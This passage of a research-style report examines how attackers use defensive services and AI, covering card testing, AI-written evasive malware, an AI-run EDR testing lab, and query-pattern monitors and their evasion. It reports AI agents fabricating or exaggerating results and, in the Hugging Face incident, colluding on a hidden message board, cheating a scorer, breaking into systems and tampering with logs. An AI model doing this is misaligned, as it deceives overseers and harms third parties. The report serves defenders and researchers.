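Vague refusal messages make things harder for honest buyers. Someone who has mistyped one digit has to check everything again, and may give up or call the bank. The bank can give a better explanation than the shop because it can first confirm that it is talking to the cardholder. Vague wording also hides only the extra detail in a refusal. A tester still learns from an approval that the card works, so merchants also need to limit how many answers anyone can get.

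Merchants can also delay their responses to payment attempts. Two of the websites in the Newcastle study took longer to process each payment after several failures, and Visa's merchant guide recommends random pauses. These delays add up to a lot of time over thousands of attempts but are hardly noticeable to a buyer who makes one mistake. They are less effective against a tester who makes only a few attempts at a shop.

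### When the shopper is an AI agent

Visa's 2023 guide advised merchants to prevent automated scripts from using their payment pages. At the time, almost any software that filled in a payment form looked suspicious. Now some people ask AI agents to find a product, compare prices and pay for it. In October 2025, Visa cited Adobe data showing that AI-driven traffic to American shopping websites had grown by more than 4,700% in a year (Visa, 2025). The starting level was probably low, and much of the traffic may not have led to a purchase, but a merchant that blocked every automated visitor would already have turned away some real customers.

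A legitimate shopping agent can behave much like a card-testing bot. It works quickly and may send purchases for many people from the same group of computers. Visa's *From bot to buyer* says that agents' purchases often set off the patterns that older fraud systems were built to block. A merchant that relaxes those systems to let agents in may also admit more card testers. The merchant therefore needs to know whose agent is visiting, as well as whether the visitor is a machine.

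Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help merchants do this. Visa developed it with Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, and took advice from payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen. An approved agent attaches a digital signature to its requests. The agent has a secret key for making signatures and a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains what the merchant's software does with each request:

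1. It rebuilds the text that the agent should have signed, using details of the request.
2. It uses the agent's public key to check the signature against that text.
3. If the two match, it can treat the request as coming from that agent and as unaltered on the way.

The request can also include payment details, whether the customer already has an account with the merchant, and the agent's purpose, such as buying a particular product. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, a merchant should establish before a sale that it recognises the agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person who has proved their identity, and that this person gave the agent valid instructions to buy.

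Visa combines the signatures with "Know Your Agent" checks on the companies that provide agents. It can also replace a customer's card number with a token, a substitute number that only one authorised agent can use, according to Visa's *Security and Trust*. This could make card testing less rewarding, because a token stolen from one agent should be useless to another, whereas an ordinary stolen card number may work in many shops.

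A valid signature does not prove that the person behind an agent is honest. A criminal might open an account with an approved agent's provider and give the agent a stolen card. But the purchase would come through a company that Visa has vetted, which could close the account and help investigators trace it. That protection depends on how carefully the provider checks its customers, much as the security of SentinelOne's licences depends partly on its resellers.

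A missing signature is also weak evidence of fraud, because small developers may not have joined the scheme and some customers may run agents on their own computers. In October 2026, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Until such schemes cover most shopping agents, merchants that don't want to turn away legitimate agents will have to judge unsigned ones by their behaviour.

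## What AI attackers have been shown to do

Most of the testers described so far were people or ordinary scripts. Since 2025, AI and security companies have also reported on many attackers who use AI. Accounts of these cases often don't distinguish between three claims that need different evidence: that AI writes code meant to avoid detection, that AI runs attacks with little human direction, and that AI uses a defensive service's verdicts to improve its output, which is the only one of the three that makes the service an oracle.

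Attackers have clearly used AI to write evasive code and to do most of the work of an attack. There is much less evidence that AI learns from verdicts. There seem to be two published cases in real operations, one by criminals and one by a group linked to the Russian state. The criminals' testing still depended on human review, and neither case includes a reliable measure of how much the verdicts helped.

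The claims also require different defences. Restricting access to a malware scanner may stop an attacker from finding out whether malware will evade detection, but it can't stop a language model from writing the malware.

### Code meant to avoid detection

Google's reports on attackers' use of AI contain some of the most detailed published evidence of evasive code. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program Google found in June 2025. Its "Thinking Robot" module periodically sends Gemini, Google's language model, requests for new code that antivirus software won't recognise. Another version was meant to have Gemini rewrite all the program's code every hour.

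Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and could not compromise a victim's device. Its developer had disabled the function that would have updated the program with code from Gemini, and had limited how often the program could call Gemini.

The same report describes malware that did query a language model in live operations. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a program called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. But PROMPTSTEAL queried its model for commands to collect documents and system information, not for help avoiding antivirus software.

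Google first saw HONESTCUE, another program that uses Gemini, in September 2025. HONESTCUE requests the code for its second stage from Gemini, and that stage downloads and runs further malware. Google thinks generating the code this way is meant to make the program harder to recognise. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* concluded that HONESTCUE was probably the work of one person or a small group and still a proof of concept.

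The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, malware that Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless code that a language model wrote as a decoy. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, which has nothing to do with its purpose. CANFAIL has comments marking certain blocks as unused, which suggests that the attackers asked a model for filler and did not tidy up the result.

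| Malware | What the language model supplied | Stage when reported | Sign of testing against a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New code for the program itself, with updating disabled | Development or testing | None reported |
| HONESTCUE | Code for the second stage | Probably proof of concept | One VirusTotal account may have been testing it |
| CANFAIL | Decoy code | Live operations | None reported |
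| LONGSTREAM | Decoy code | Live operations | None reported |

Other companies' evidence suggests that attackers often use AI to write malicious code. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. A summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), reports that 67.3% of these accounts (about 560) had used AI to make attack tools such as malware. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, and attack tools aren't necessarily designed to avoid detection. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iran-linked group that used Claude to build a tool for disguising its malware.

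It is therefore well established that attackers use AI to write code meant to avoid detection, but much less clear how well that code works. Google's reports don't compare how often antivirus products catch these programs with and without the AI-written parts. Careless decoy code may even give defenders something new to look for.

### Why a model's code is not a verdict

PROMPTFLUX requests new code from Gemini and receives a draft, x′, without the detector's verdict on it, f(x′). Gemini may have learned in training what antivirus products tend to flag, so its draft may be better than a random change, but it has not tested the draft against the victim's antivirus software.

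If an attacker believes that a draft has a 60% chance of passing, the verdict on it would carry 0.97 bits of information by the formula in the first section. Asking the model again produces another draft but leaves the attacker just as uncertain about the first. If PROMPTFLUX had rewritten itself every hour for 30 days, it would have gone through 720 versions without a verdict on any of them, except that it would have stopped running once antivirus software removed it.

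A model can help an attacker a great deal even without verdicts from defensive services. In the *CoER* experiment described earlier, about three quarters of the automated attacker's successes came from its existing knowledge, which restricting access to those services would not remove.

If a defender uses a language model to judge files, an attacker could ask the same model whether a program looks harmful and get an answer close to the defender's own. The model could then supply verdicts as well as code. PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE requested only code from Gemini.

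HONESTCUE is the only one of the four programs in the table with a reported link to a defensive service. Google found many samples with small differences between them, and a single VirusTotal submitter who was "potentially testing antivirus capabilities". If so, the developer used a language model for code and VirusTotal to check whether antivirus products detected the samples. But Google does not report that an AI agent uploaded the samples or read the results. A person could have done both by hand, as Comment Crew's programmers apparently did years earlier. The submissions also helped Google infer who was behind the program and how far its development had progressed.

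### Attacks with little human direction

The best-known case of a largely automated attack is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

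The group's operators chose the targets, and software then divided each attack into smaller tasks for several copies of Claude. The copies searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data they found. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

People had to approve the most important steps, such as exploiting a weakness, using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and choosing which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack, so the person's share was at most about 14% of the combined time.

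Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable its models and safeguards appear, and it could see only the part of the campaign that used Claude. But the report contains details that reflect badly on both Claude and its safeguards. The group got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security companies. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims.

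This unreliability could make a defensive service more useful to an AI attacker, because an operator whose agent may wrongly report that its malware will evade detection has a reason to check with a real detector. In this campaign, however, the group used mostly existing open-source tools and little malware of its own, so it presumably had less need for a malware scanner. Anthropic's report doesn't describe Claude using one.

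Anthropic's September 2026 report suggests that this way of working has since spread to criminals and political activists. In one theft by suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, AI agents did nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. In another case, a financially motivated attacker used the same infrastructure to attack roughly 30 AI companies in about four days.

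In these operations, people still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation did not always mean more damage. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, so the report may understate what an attacker could do with the best models now available.

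*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that was designed to need even less supervision. The security company Symantec caught it in the summer of 2026 using a honeypot, a decoy system that looks like an unprotected AI service. The agent was looking for other people's language models to run on, and it sent the honeypot its full set of instructions.

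These instructions allowed the agent to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. They described about 74 tools for finding targets, breaking into websites, stealing data and controlling infected computers. The agent could also install software to mine cryptocurrency and reinfect computers it had lost control of.

The honeypot did not run any of the attacker's tools, so the case is evidence of what the agent's operators wanted it to do, not of what it could achieve. An agent allowed to take 100,000 actions might get stuck after 50. Poireault's description of the tools also does not mention a malware scanner or any other defensive service.

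An autonomous agent needs feedback, but it can get this from its targets. In the Chinese campaign, Claude could check whether an attack had worked by how the target's computers responded. PROMPTSPY, an Android program in Google's May 2026 report, repeatedly sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. An oracle makes similar feedback loops possible, but with information from a detector instead of the victim's device.

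### The ransomware-linked testing lab

The clearest criminal case of AI using a detector's verdicts comes from Sophos, a security company that sells an EDR product. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker who ran a lab for testing tools against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Sophos linked the lab to known ransomware and data-theft operations. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reported the discovery on 2 June.

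The attacker set up three virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run inside a real one. One had Sophos's EDR product, another had CrowdStrike's, and the third had no EDR, for comparison. The attacker gave several AI agents separate jobs. One, which used Claude Opus 4.5, set rules for the others, and another tested the attacker's tools against the EDR products. The rest handled supporting tasks such as documentation and setting up machines.

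The attacker used this system to develop nearly 80 modules for a program meant to get malware past security products. According to the agents' reports, most attempts failed at first, but almost all the modules succeeded after several rounds of changes. Taken at face value, these reports describe AI using a defensive product's verdicts to improve malware.

Sophos found that the lab's own test records don't necessarily support the claimed success, and it could not explain the discrepancy. The agents may have exaggerated their results, as Claude did in the Chinese espionage campaign, or the records may have been incomplete. The case therefore doesn't provide a reliable success rate.

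People also took part in the testing cycle. Sophos describes a structured engineering process with human review, in which AI mainly coordinated the work and supported experiments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* adds that the malware contained no AI. PROMPTFLUX, by contrast, had a language model built into the malware but no verdicts to guide it.

Sophos caught the attacker through the testing. It noticed an unfamiliar computer, registered under a customer's account, that was setting off alerts about malicious files in a folder named "test". Investigators followed these files to the attacker's code repository. Sophos doesn't explain how the computer got into the customer's account, but one possibility is stolen access of the kind SentinelOne described.

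The amount of testing probably made the lab easier to notice. The hackers who stole card data from a US retailer in 2013 needed only four scans. Testing 80 modules once on each of two EDR machines would take 160 runs, and the modules went through several versions. An AI agent makes this much testing practical, but any failure on a live EDR product may alert the defender.

### Malware that agents rebuilt after detection

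In the espionage case, people seem to have been less involved in the testing. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group it calls GTG-20006, whose targets included Ukrainian and European governments, drone makers and people connected to US foreign policy. Anthropic's findings agree with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

GTG-20006 used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product detected it, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware on their own, and they were supposed to continue until it went undetected. The group then placed the finished version on servers for use in live operations. People still decided whom to attack.

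This is the closest any public case comes to an AI agent that tests and revises without a person in the loop. But Anthropic doesn't name the security products or say where the agents got the products' verdicts, which may have come from copies in a lab, an online scanner, or victims' computers. Anthropic does report that the group used Claude to change and redeploy malware that security products had flagged on victims' networks.

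A limit on queries might slow down an agent that gets its verdicts from an online scanner. But it would do nothing if the agent learned from alerts on the victims' networks, because the defender's product has to react there to protect its user.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, how often they succeeded or how long each new version remained undetected. It concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get around detections faster than defenders can write and deploy them. The case is good evidence that a serious attacker automated the cycle, but weak evidence about how much the attacker gained.

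Some of the group's malware was also designed to stop victims' computers from receiving new detection signatures. Any test results would then have stayed useful for longer, because a computer that has stopped updating still uses the signatures the attacker may have tested against. Defenders therefore have good reason to investigate when a computer stops receiving updates.

### Related cases and how much remains hidden

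Other attackers have tested their work on defensive products without using the products' verdicts on whether a file is harmful. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group whose AI agents searched for unknown flaws in a major security product and tried out attacks on it in the group's own lab, where they learned whether the attacks worked. The case shows that attackers can keep AI agents working on a defender's product for long periods, even while the operators are away.

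Some AI developers try to train their models on the hidden reasoning of competitors' models. Anthropic has safeguards against this, and one developer used them as an oracle. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each asking for the reasoning in a different way. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the developer then used the few successful approaches in a larger campaign.

This closely resembles malware testing, since the developer used the rejections to find out what would pass before trying it on a large scale. It is also better measured than most real cases. But Anthropic doesn't say whether an AI agent devised the requests, and the developer wanted training data, not a way to attack anyone.

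In laboratory tests by the security company Outflank in 2025, a small model trained on a detector's verdicts evaded that detector about 8% of the time.

The two cases found in real operations may be an undercount, because no company is well placed to find more. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, but not necessarily the results from a detector on their computer. An EDR company can see alerts from its own product if the attacker's copy is still connected. VirusTotal can see uploaded files, but not what wrote them. The agent in Symantec's honeypot was looking for other people's models to run on, which would also have hidden it from an AI company that bans abusive accounts.

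Security companies can also make the opposite mistake of seeing AI where there is none. Sophos reviewed 86 cases from the year to June 2026 that its staff had tagged as involving AI, and confirmed only 34 as hostile use of AI. It added four cases, including the testing lab, that its analysts had found in other investigations. The review is a good reason to check what the AI did in each reported case, but it doesn't show how common AI-driven testing is.

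### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks with an automatic scorer. No criminal was directing them, so the incident is useful evidence of what capable agents may do when another system judges whether they have succeeded.

Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an attack by AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the attack as a coordinated effort over several days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged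 more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full report that the agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

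The scorer resembled a detector in that the agents wanted it to accept work it was supposed to reject. They worked hard to understand it and shared what they learned. An agent trying to get a file past a malware scanner might do the same, even if its operator had never suggested studying the scanner. Defenders who judge each account separately could miss this kind of cooperation, in which one agent uses what another has learned.

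But the incident is not evidence that AI agents can defeat commercial defensive services. The scorer checked whether agents had completed a task, not whether a file, message or payment was harmful. The agents also broke into another company's systems to look for information about the scorer, so their progress doesn't show how much they could have learned just by submitting work and reading the verdicts.

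A commercial service would also have posed different obstacles, such as VirusTotal's sharing of uploads or a card network's blocks. The incident does show that defenders can't assume an agent will limit itself to the queries a service allows. It may also try to break into the systems behind the service if it can learn more that way.

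## Rate limits and query-pattern monitoring

An attacker who can't break into a defensive service can still use the queries it allows everyone. The simplest way to restrict these is a rate limit on each account. Rate limits take few resources to run, and most honest users never reach them. But one attacker may have many accounts, each with its own limit. Some defenders therefore also look for signs that queries, perhaps from different accounts, are part of the same test.

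### What a rate limit buys

A rate limit turns a number of queries into a length of time. If an attacker needs Q verdicts and has n accounts, each allowed L queries a day, the testing takes at least

T = Q / (nL)

days. At 500 queries a day, the quota on VirusTotal's older public API, 10,000 verdicts take one account 20 days. That delay is useful if the detector changes in the meantime. In the 2017 example described earlier, most antivirus companies seem to have started detecting a new file within four days, so someone who needed 20 would spend most of the time testing against engines that had already learned from the first uploads.

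With 20 accounts, however, the same 10,000 verdicts take one day. An attacker who wants Q verdicts in T days, with a limit of L per account per day, needs Q/(LT) accounts. If each account costs c, the rate limit adds cQ/(LT) to the attacker's testing costs. At an assumed $5 per account, getting 10,000 verdicts in a day would cost an extra $100. If accounts are free, the limit adds no cost. Halving the quota or doubling the price of an account would double the added cost, but a lower quota mostly affects honest customers with a lot to check, while a higher price affects everyone who signs up.

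The effect of a rate limit also depends on how many verdicts the attacker needs. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer needed a median of 9,000 to 261,000. At 500 a day, one account would take between 18 days and 17 months to get that many. The hackers who robbed a US retailer in 2013 needed only four, too few for any practical limit to stop. An AI agent that knows the field well probably needs a number between these two. Honest auditors, such as Hartmann and colleagues, need far more queries than any of these attackers.

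### When extra accounts are cheap

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that some attackers were automatically registering accounts with AI companies, pooling them, and cycling through them to get past usage limits. Free trials covered part of the cost. The attackers wanted access to language models, but a malware scanner or moderation API that lets anyone sign up has the same weakness. Google suggests that providers look for network data that reveals the services attackers use to pool accounts.

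Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. Under a daily cap of 500 exchanges, the average account could still have made all of them in less than a day and a half.

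Use per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges with only hundreds of accounts, or at least 3,400 each, so a cap would have slowed it down more. But the companies often bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. Anthropic used the report to argue for export controls and has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, but its account counts are still some of the best public evidence of how little a per-account limit may hinder a well-funded customer.

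### Judging queries together

A rate limit counts queries without looking at what they contain. Query-pattern monitoring compares their content as well. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define the difference formally. An ordinary detector computes C(xₜ) from the current query xₜ alone. A monitor that keeps state computes

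C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁),

where Sₜ₋₁ is a record of earlier queries. It then updates the record with a rule U, so that Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ). The history h in earlier sections, such as the alerts that built up in Microsoft's Defender, is a record of this kind. The rule U matters because it determines what the defender keeps and for how long. A rate limit is the simplest case, in which S is just a count for each account.

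Most research on these monitors started with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker tries to alter a picture so that it looks unchanged to a person but the classifier labels it wrongly. Automated methods do this by sending thousands of nearly identical pictures and watching the labels. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), a typical monitor gives the classifier a way to summarise each query, a store of past summaries, and a threshold for deciding that two summaries are too similar. Monitors differ mainly in how they summarise queries.

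In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built what they believed was the first monitor to detect such attacks from the history of queries. It saves each account's recent pictures as lists of 256 numbers, computed so that similar-looking pictures get similar lists. When a new picture arrives, the monitor finds the 50 most similar ones from that account and averages their distances from it. If the average falls below a threshold, the service closes the account.

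The researchers counted how many of an attacker's accounts would be closed. Two existing attack methods still succeeded every time, but one would have had 288 accounts closed on average and the other 6,377, which is about 51 queries per account in both cases. The monitor needs 50 earlier pictures before it can flag anything, so it caught these attacks almost as early as it could, but it would never have flagged an attacker who needed fewer than 50 queries.

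Closing an account also shows the attacker that the latest queries looked too similar, so the monitor can itself become an oracle. Chen and colleagues suggested delaying the ban. If a service closes accounts only when their number of queries reaches a power of two, and no account makes more than about a million, a ban can come at only 21 points and reveals at most log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits. However, the delay gives the attacker more queries from each account, so they may need only half as many accounts.

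A monitor that checks each account separately still can't connect an attacker's queries across several accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that attackers have many accounts, so it compares each picture with recent pictures from all users. It turns samples of a picture into short fingerprints and flags the picture if enough of them match an earlier one. It detected most attacks after two to six queries, although they needed thousands to succeed. It also rejected each flagged query instead of only banning the account, so an attacker who continued from a new account made no progress. In these tests, persistent attackers never succeeded against Blacklight, but they succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' monitor.

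Blacklight depends on honest users rarely sending nearly identical pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that a surveillance camera sends such pictures all day. Their monitor therefore also checks how the classifier's scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, which leaves a pattern in the scores that a camera's pictures don't produce. The monitor's false-positive rate was at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier system.

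The same idea could work for defensive services, but it might also flag the chatbot developers described earlier, who adjust their models based on a moderation API's scores.

Malware detectors need a different kind of monitor from image classifiers because a program has to keep working after each change, so its successive versions differ in other ways than those of an image, which can change slightly in thousands of places. Rashid and Such (2023), in *MalProtect*, tested several earlier monitors on malware detectors and found them much less effective there. Their own monitor scores several indicators of an attack from 0 to 1, such as the program features that queries share and the distance between queries. A trained model then combines the scores to decide whether an attack is under way.

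MalProtect reduced the rate at which attacks got past Android and Windows malware detectors by more than 80%. Like Blacklight, it treats the queries of all users as one stream. But Rashid and Such tested it on research datasets that describe each program by a list of features. A public scanner receives whole files, many of them from honest developers who upload successive versions of a program. The experiments can't show how often MalProtect would mistake these developers for attackers.

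### A monitor for AI agents

Text is harder to compare than pictures because an attacker can reword a request freely and many honest users ask a language model for similar things. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor designed to catch attackers who split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces and give them to AI agents in different accounts. In the paper's tests, a standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught only about 20% of these attacks, at a setting where it caught almost every attack that stayed in one conversation.

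Dividing a task isn't the same as testing malware on a scanner, but to catch either, a defender has to connect queries that look harmless or unimportant on their own. Brown and colleagues' system handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is itself a language model, reads the request in its conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
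3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of related conversations from all accounts. The conversation joins the nearest cluster if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. If the request is suspicious but not enough to refuse outright, or if suspicion has built up in its cluster, a reviewing language model reads it together with the most suspicious earlier conversations and decides whether to allow it.

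The system adds the highest suspicion scores in a cluster and sends the case for review if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a service refuses single requests that score 0.9 or more, and reviews a cluster when its five highest scores add up to more than 2. Five requests that each score 0.5 would pass on their own, but their total of 2.5 would trigger a review.

The monitor has to work while users wait, so the system compares each request only with the cluster centres. Comparing it with every earlier conversation would take too long on a busy service. The reviewing model is slower, but few requests reach it. As a result, the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

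The researchers mixed attacks on cybersecurity exercises into recorded conversations with coding agents and web assistants, first with 10 and then with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The table compares the two monitors at similar false-positive rates.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmless conversations refused | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 2.72% | 75.0% |
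| 10 | Across accounts | 2.35% to 3.09% | 81.1% to 87.2% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 1.47% | 65.8% |

The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At the larger scale, on a measure that reflects the slowest detections, an attack completed 25.4 harmful steps before detection instead of 37.2. Earlier detection matters because an attacker keeps whatever the agent did before the monitor reacted.

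Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly because the false-positive rates differ between the two scales, but both monitors caught fewer attacks at the larger scale. A real service may have thousands of harmless conversations for each harmful one, so the monitors could perform considerably worse there.

In a two-month exercise, six people with full access to the monitor's workings made more than 100,000 attempts to defeat it. The monitor caught people who kept retrying variations of one forbidden request, even if they changed accounts, and flagged them more often as related attempts accumulated across sessions. This is the finding closest to the oracle problem, because someone who revises malware and resubmits it produces a similar pattern of related attempts. However, nobody seems to have published a test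 of this design on a malware scanner.

The monitor "does not solve distributed misuse", in the paper's words, because an attacker who works hard enough can still hide some of the evidence. Sabolić and colleagues found that this kind of monitoring stopped existing automated searches for requests that a safety filter would let through, but that attackers who adapted to it succeeded again. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor also can't connect identities if the service can see nothing that links them. They suggest reliable ways to link identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how customers use the answers. The first two would raise c, the price of an extra account, which also determines how much a rate limit is worth.

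### Campaigns that companies noticed

Companies that monitor real traffic have caught some large campaigns. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability, especially in languages other than English. Google normally shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the attackers tried to make Gemini reveal the full text. Google identified more than 100,000 prompts. One account sending 500 prompts a day would need more than 200 days to send that many. Google reported that its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the hidden reasoning.

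Google's report doesn't give the number of prompts Gemini had answered before the systems recognised the campaign, or the number of accounts that sent them. "Real time" could mean that Google caught the first few prompts, or that it caught the campaign while it was still running. Google claims only to have "lowered the risk" of this attack, not to have stopped it. It attributed the extraction attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world, and reported no direct attacks on its models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

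Anthropic says the signs that exposed the three campaigns included shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing across DeepSeek's accounts. A single request could look innocent, such as a typical prompt that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anthropic became suspicious of such prompts when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

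Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Even so, the campaign totaled more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic doesn't say how many came before it noticed.

Copying a language model takes a huge number of queries, so these patterns were relatively easy to find. Tests of a single piece of malware may leave far less evidence, as the retail hackers' four scans did. The two companies' accounts show that monitoring can work on real traffic against someone who needs many queries, but not how many smaller campaigns it missed. Neither company gives a false-positive rate.

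### Why most flags can be wrong

The false-positive rate matters so much because attackers are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and its monitor flags 80% of the attackers and 0.1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 80 attackers and about 1,000 honest customers, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers.

In general, if p is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, d the share of attackers the monitor catches, and a the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

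pd / (pd + (1 − p)a).

The table uses the same 100 attackers and 80% catch rate and varies only the false-positive rate. The first row uses the 1.47% rate from Brown and colleagues' larger test.

| False-positive rate | Honest accounts flagged | Attackers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | about 14,700 | 80 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 80 | 44% |
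| 0.001% | about 10 | 80 | 89% |

Reducing false positives would help much more than catching every attacker. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, catching every attacker would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 7% to 9%.

Published error rates can also understate how often a service would wrongly flag honest customers, because researchers often count errors per query or per conversation. Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures, and noted that a working service might need a lower rate. If errors were independent and occurred in 0.1% of conversations, an honest customer with 100 conversations would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrong flag.

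In practice the errors are probably correlated, falling repeatedly on people whose honest work resembles testing, such as security researchers, auditors of moderation services, and developers who upload every new version of a program. A service with a low average error rate could therefore be almost unusable for the people who check whether it works.

Research benchmarks tend to obscure this problem. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, note that misuse is rare in the real world but common in datasets built to study it. They therefore avoid measures that depend on how common it is, and report how many attacks a monitor catches when its false-positive rate stays below 10%. That limit is useful for comparing monitors, but a service with a million accounts could not operate near it, because the monitor would flag up to 100,000 honest customers.

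Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first warning came early enough to be useful. The best of the 17 monitor setups they tested distinguished harmful tasks split into parts from harmless tasks with an AUC of 0.95. But all 17 did poorly at flagging the harmful tasks between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of its goal. A defensive service's monitor that identifies a tester only after the tester has received the last useful verdict can help investigators, but it doesn't protect the detector.

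The response to a flag should therefore depend on how likely the flag is to be right. Banning all 1,080 accounts in the first example would punish more than 12 honest customers for every attacker. A temporary slowdown or an extra check would do less harm. A person could also review each case. At ten minutes each, 1,080 reviews would take 180 hours, which a large company could manage, but reviewing the 14,780 flags at the 1.47% rate would take almost 2,500 hours.

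Another way to reduce the problem, illustrated by Brown and colleagues' reviewing model, is to follow a quick first check with a more careful second one. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the attackers and clears 95% of the honest customers that the first check flagged. Of the 1,080 flagged accounts, 72 attackers and 50 honest customers would remain, so 59% of the final flags would be correct. This works only if the second check uses information that the first did not. If both checks counted repetition as a sign of an attack, they would flag the same auditors.

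### What monitoring costs in privacy

To compare a query with earlier ones, a service has to keep some record of what its customers sent. Chen and colleagues saved a short list of numbers for each picture instead of the picture itself, partly because storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. Blacklight, a system by Li and colleagues, stores only one-way fingerprints, which should be impossible to turn back into pictures, and deletes its records every day or two.

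Storage costs do little to discourage a company from keeping more queries than it needs. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that storing 100 hours of queries from a customer who constantly used Google's image service at its maximum rate would cost at most $0.14 a month.

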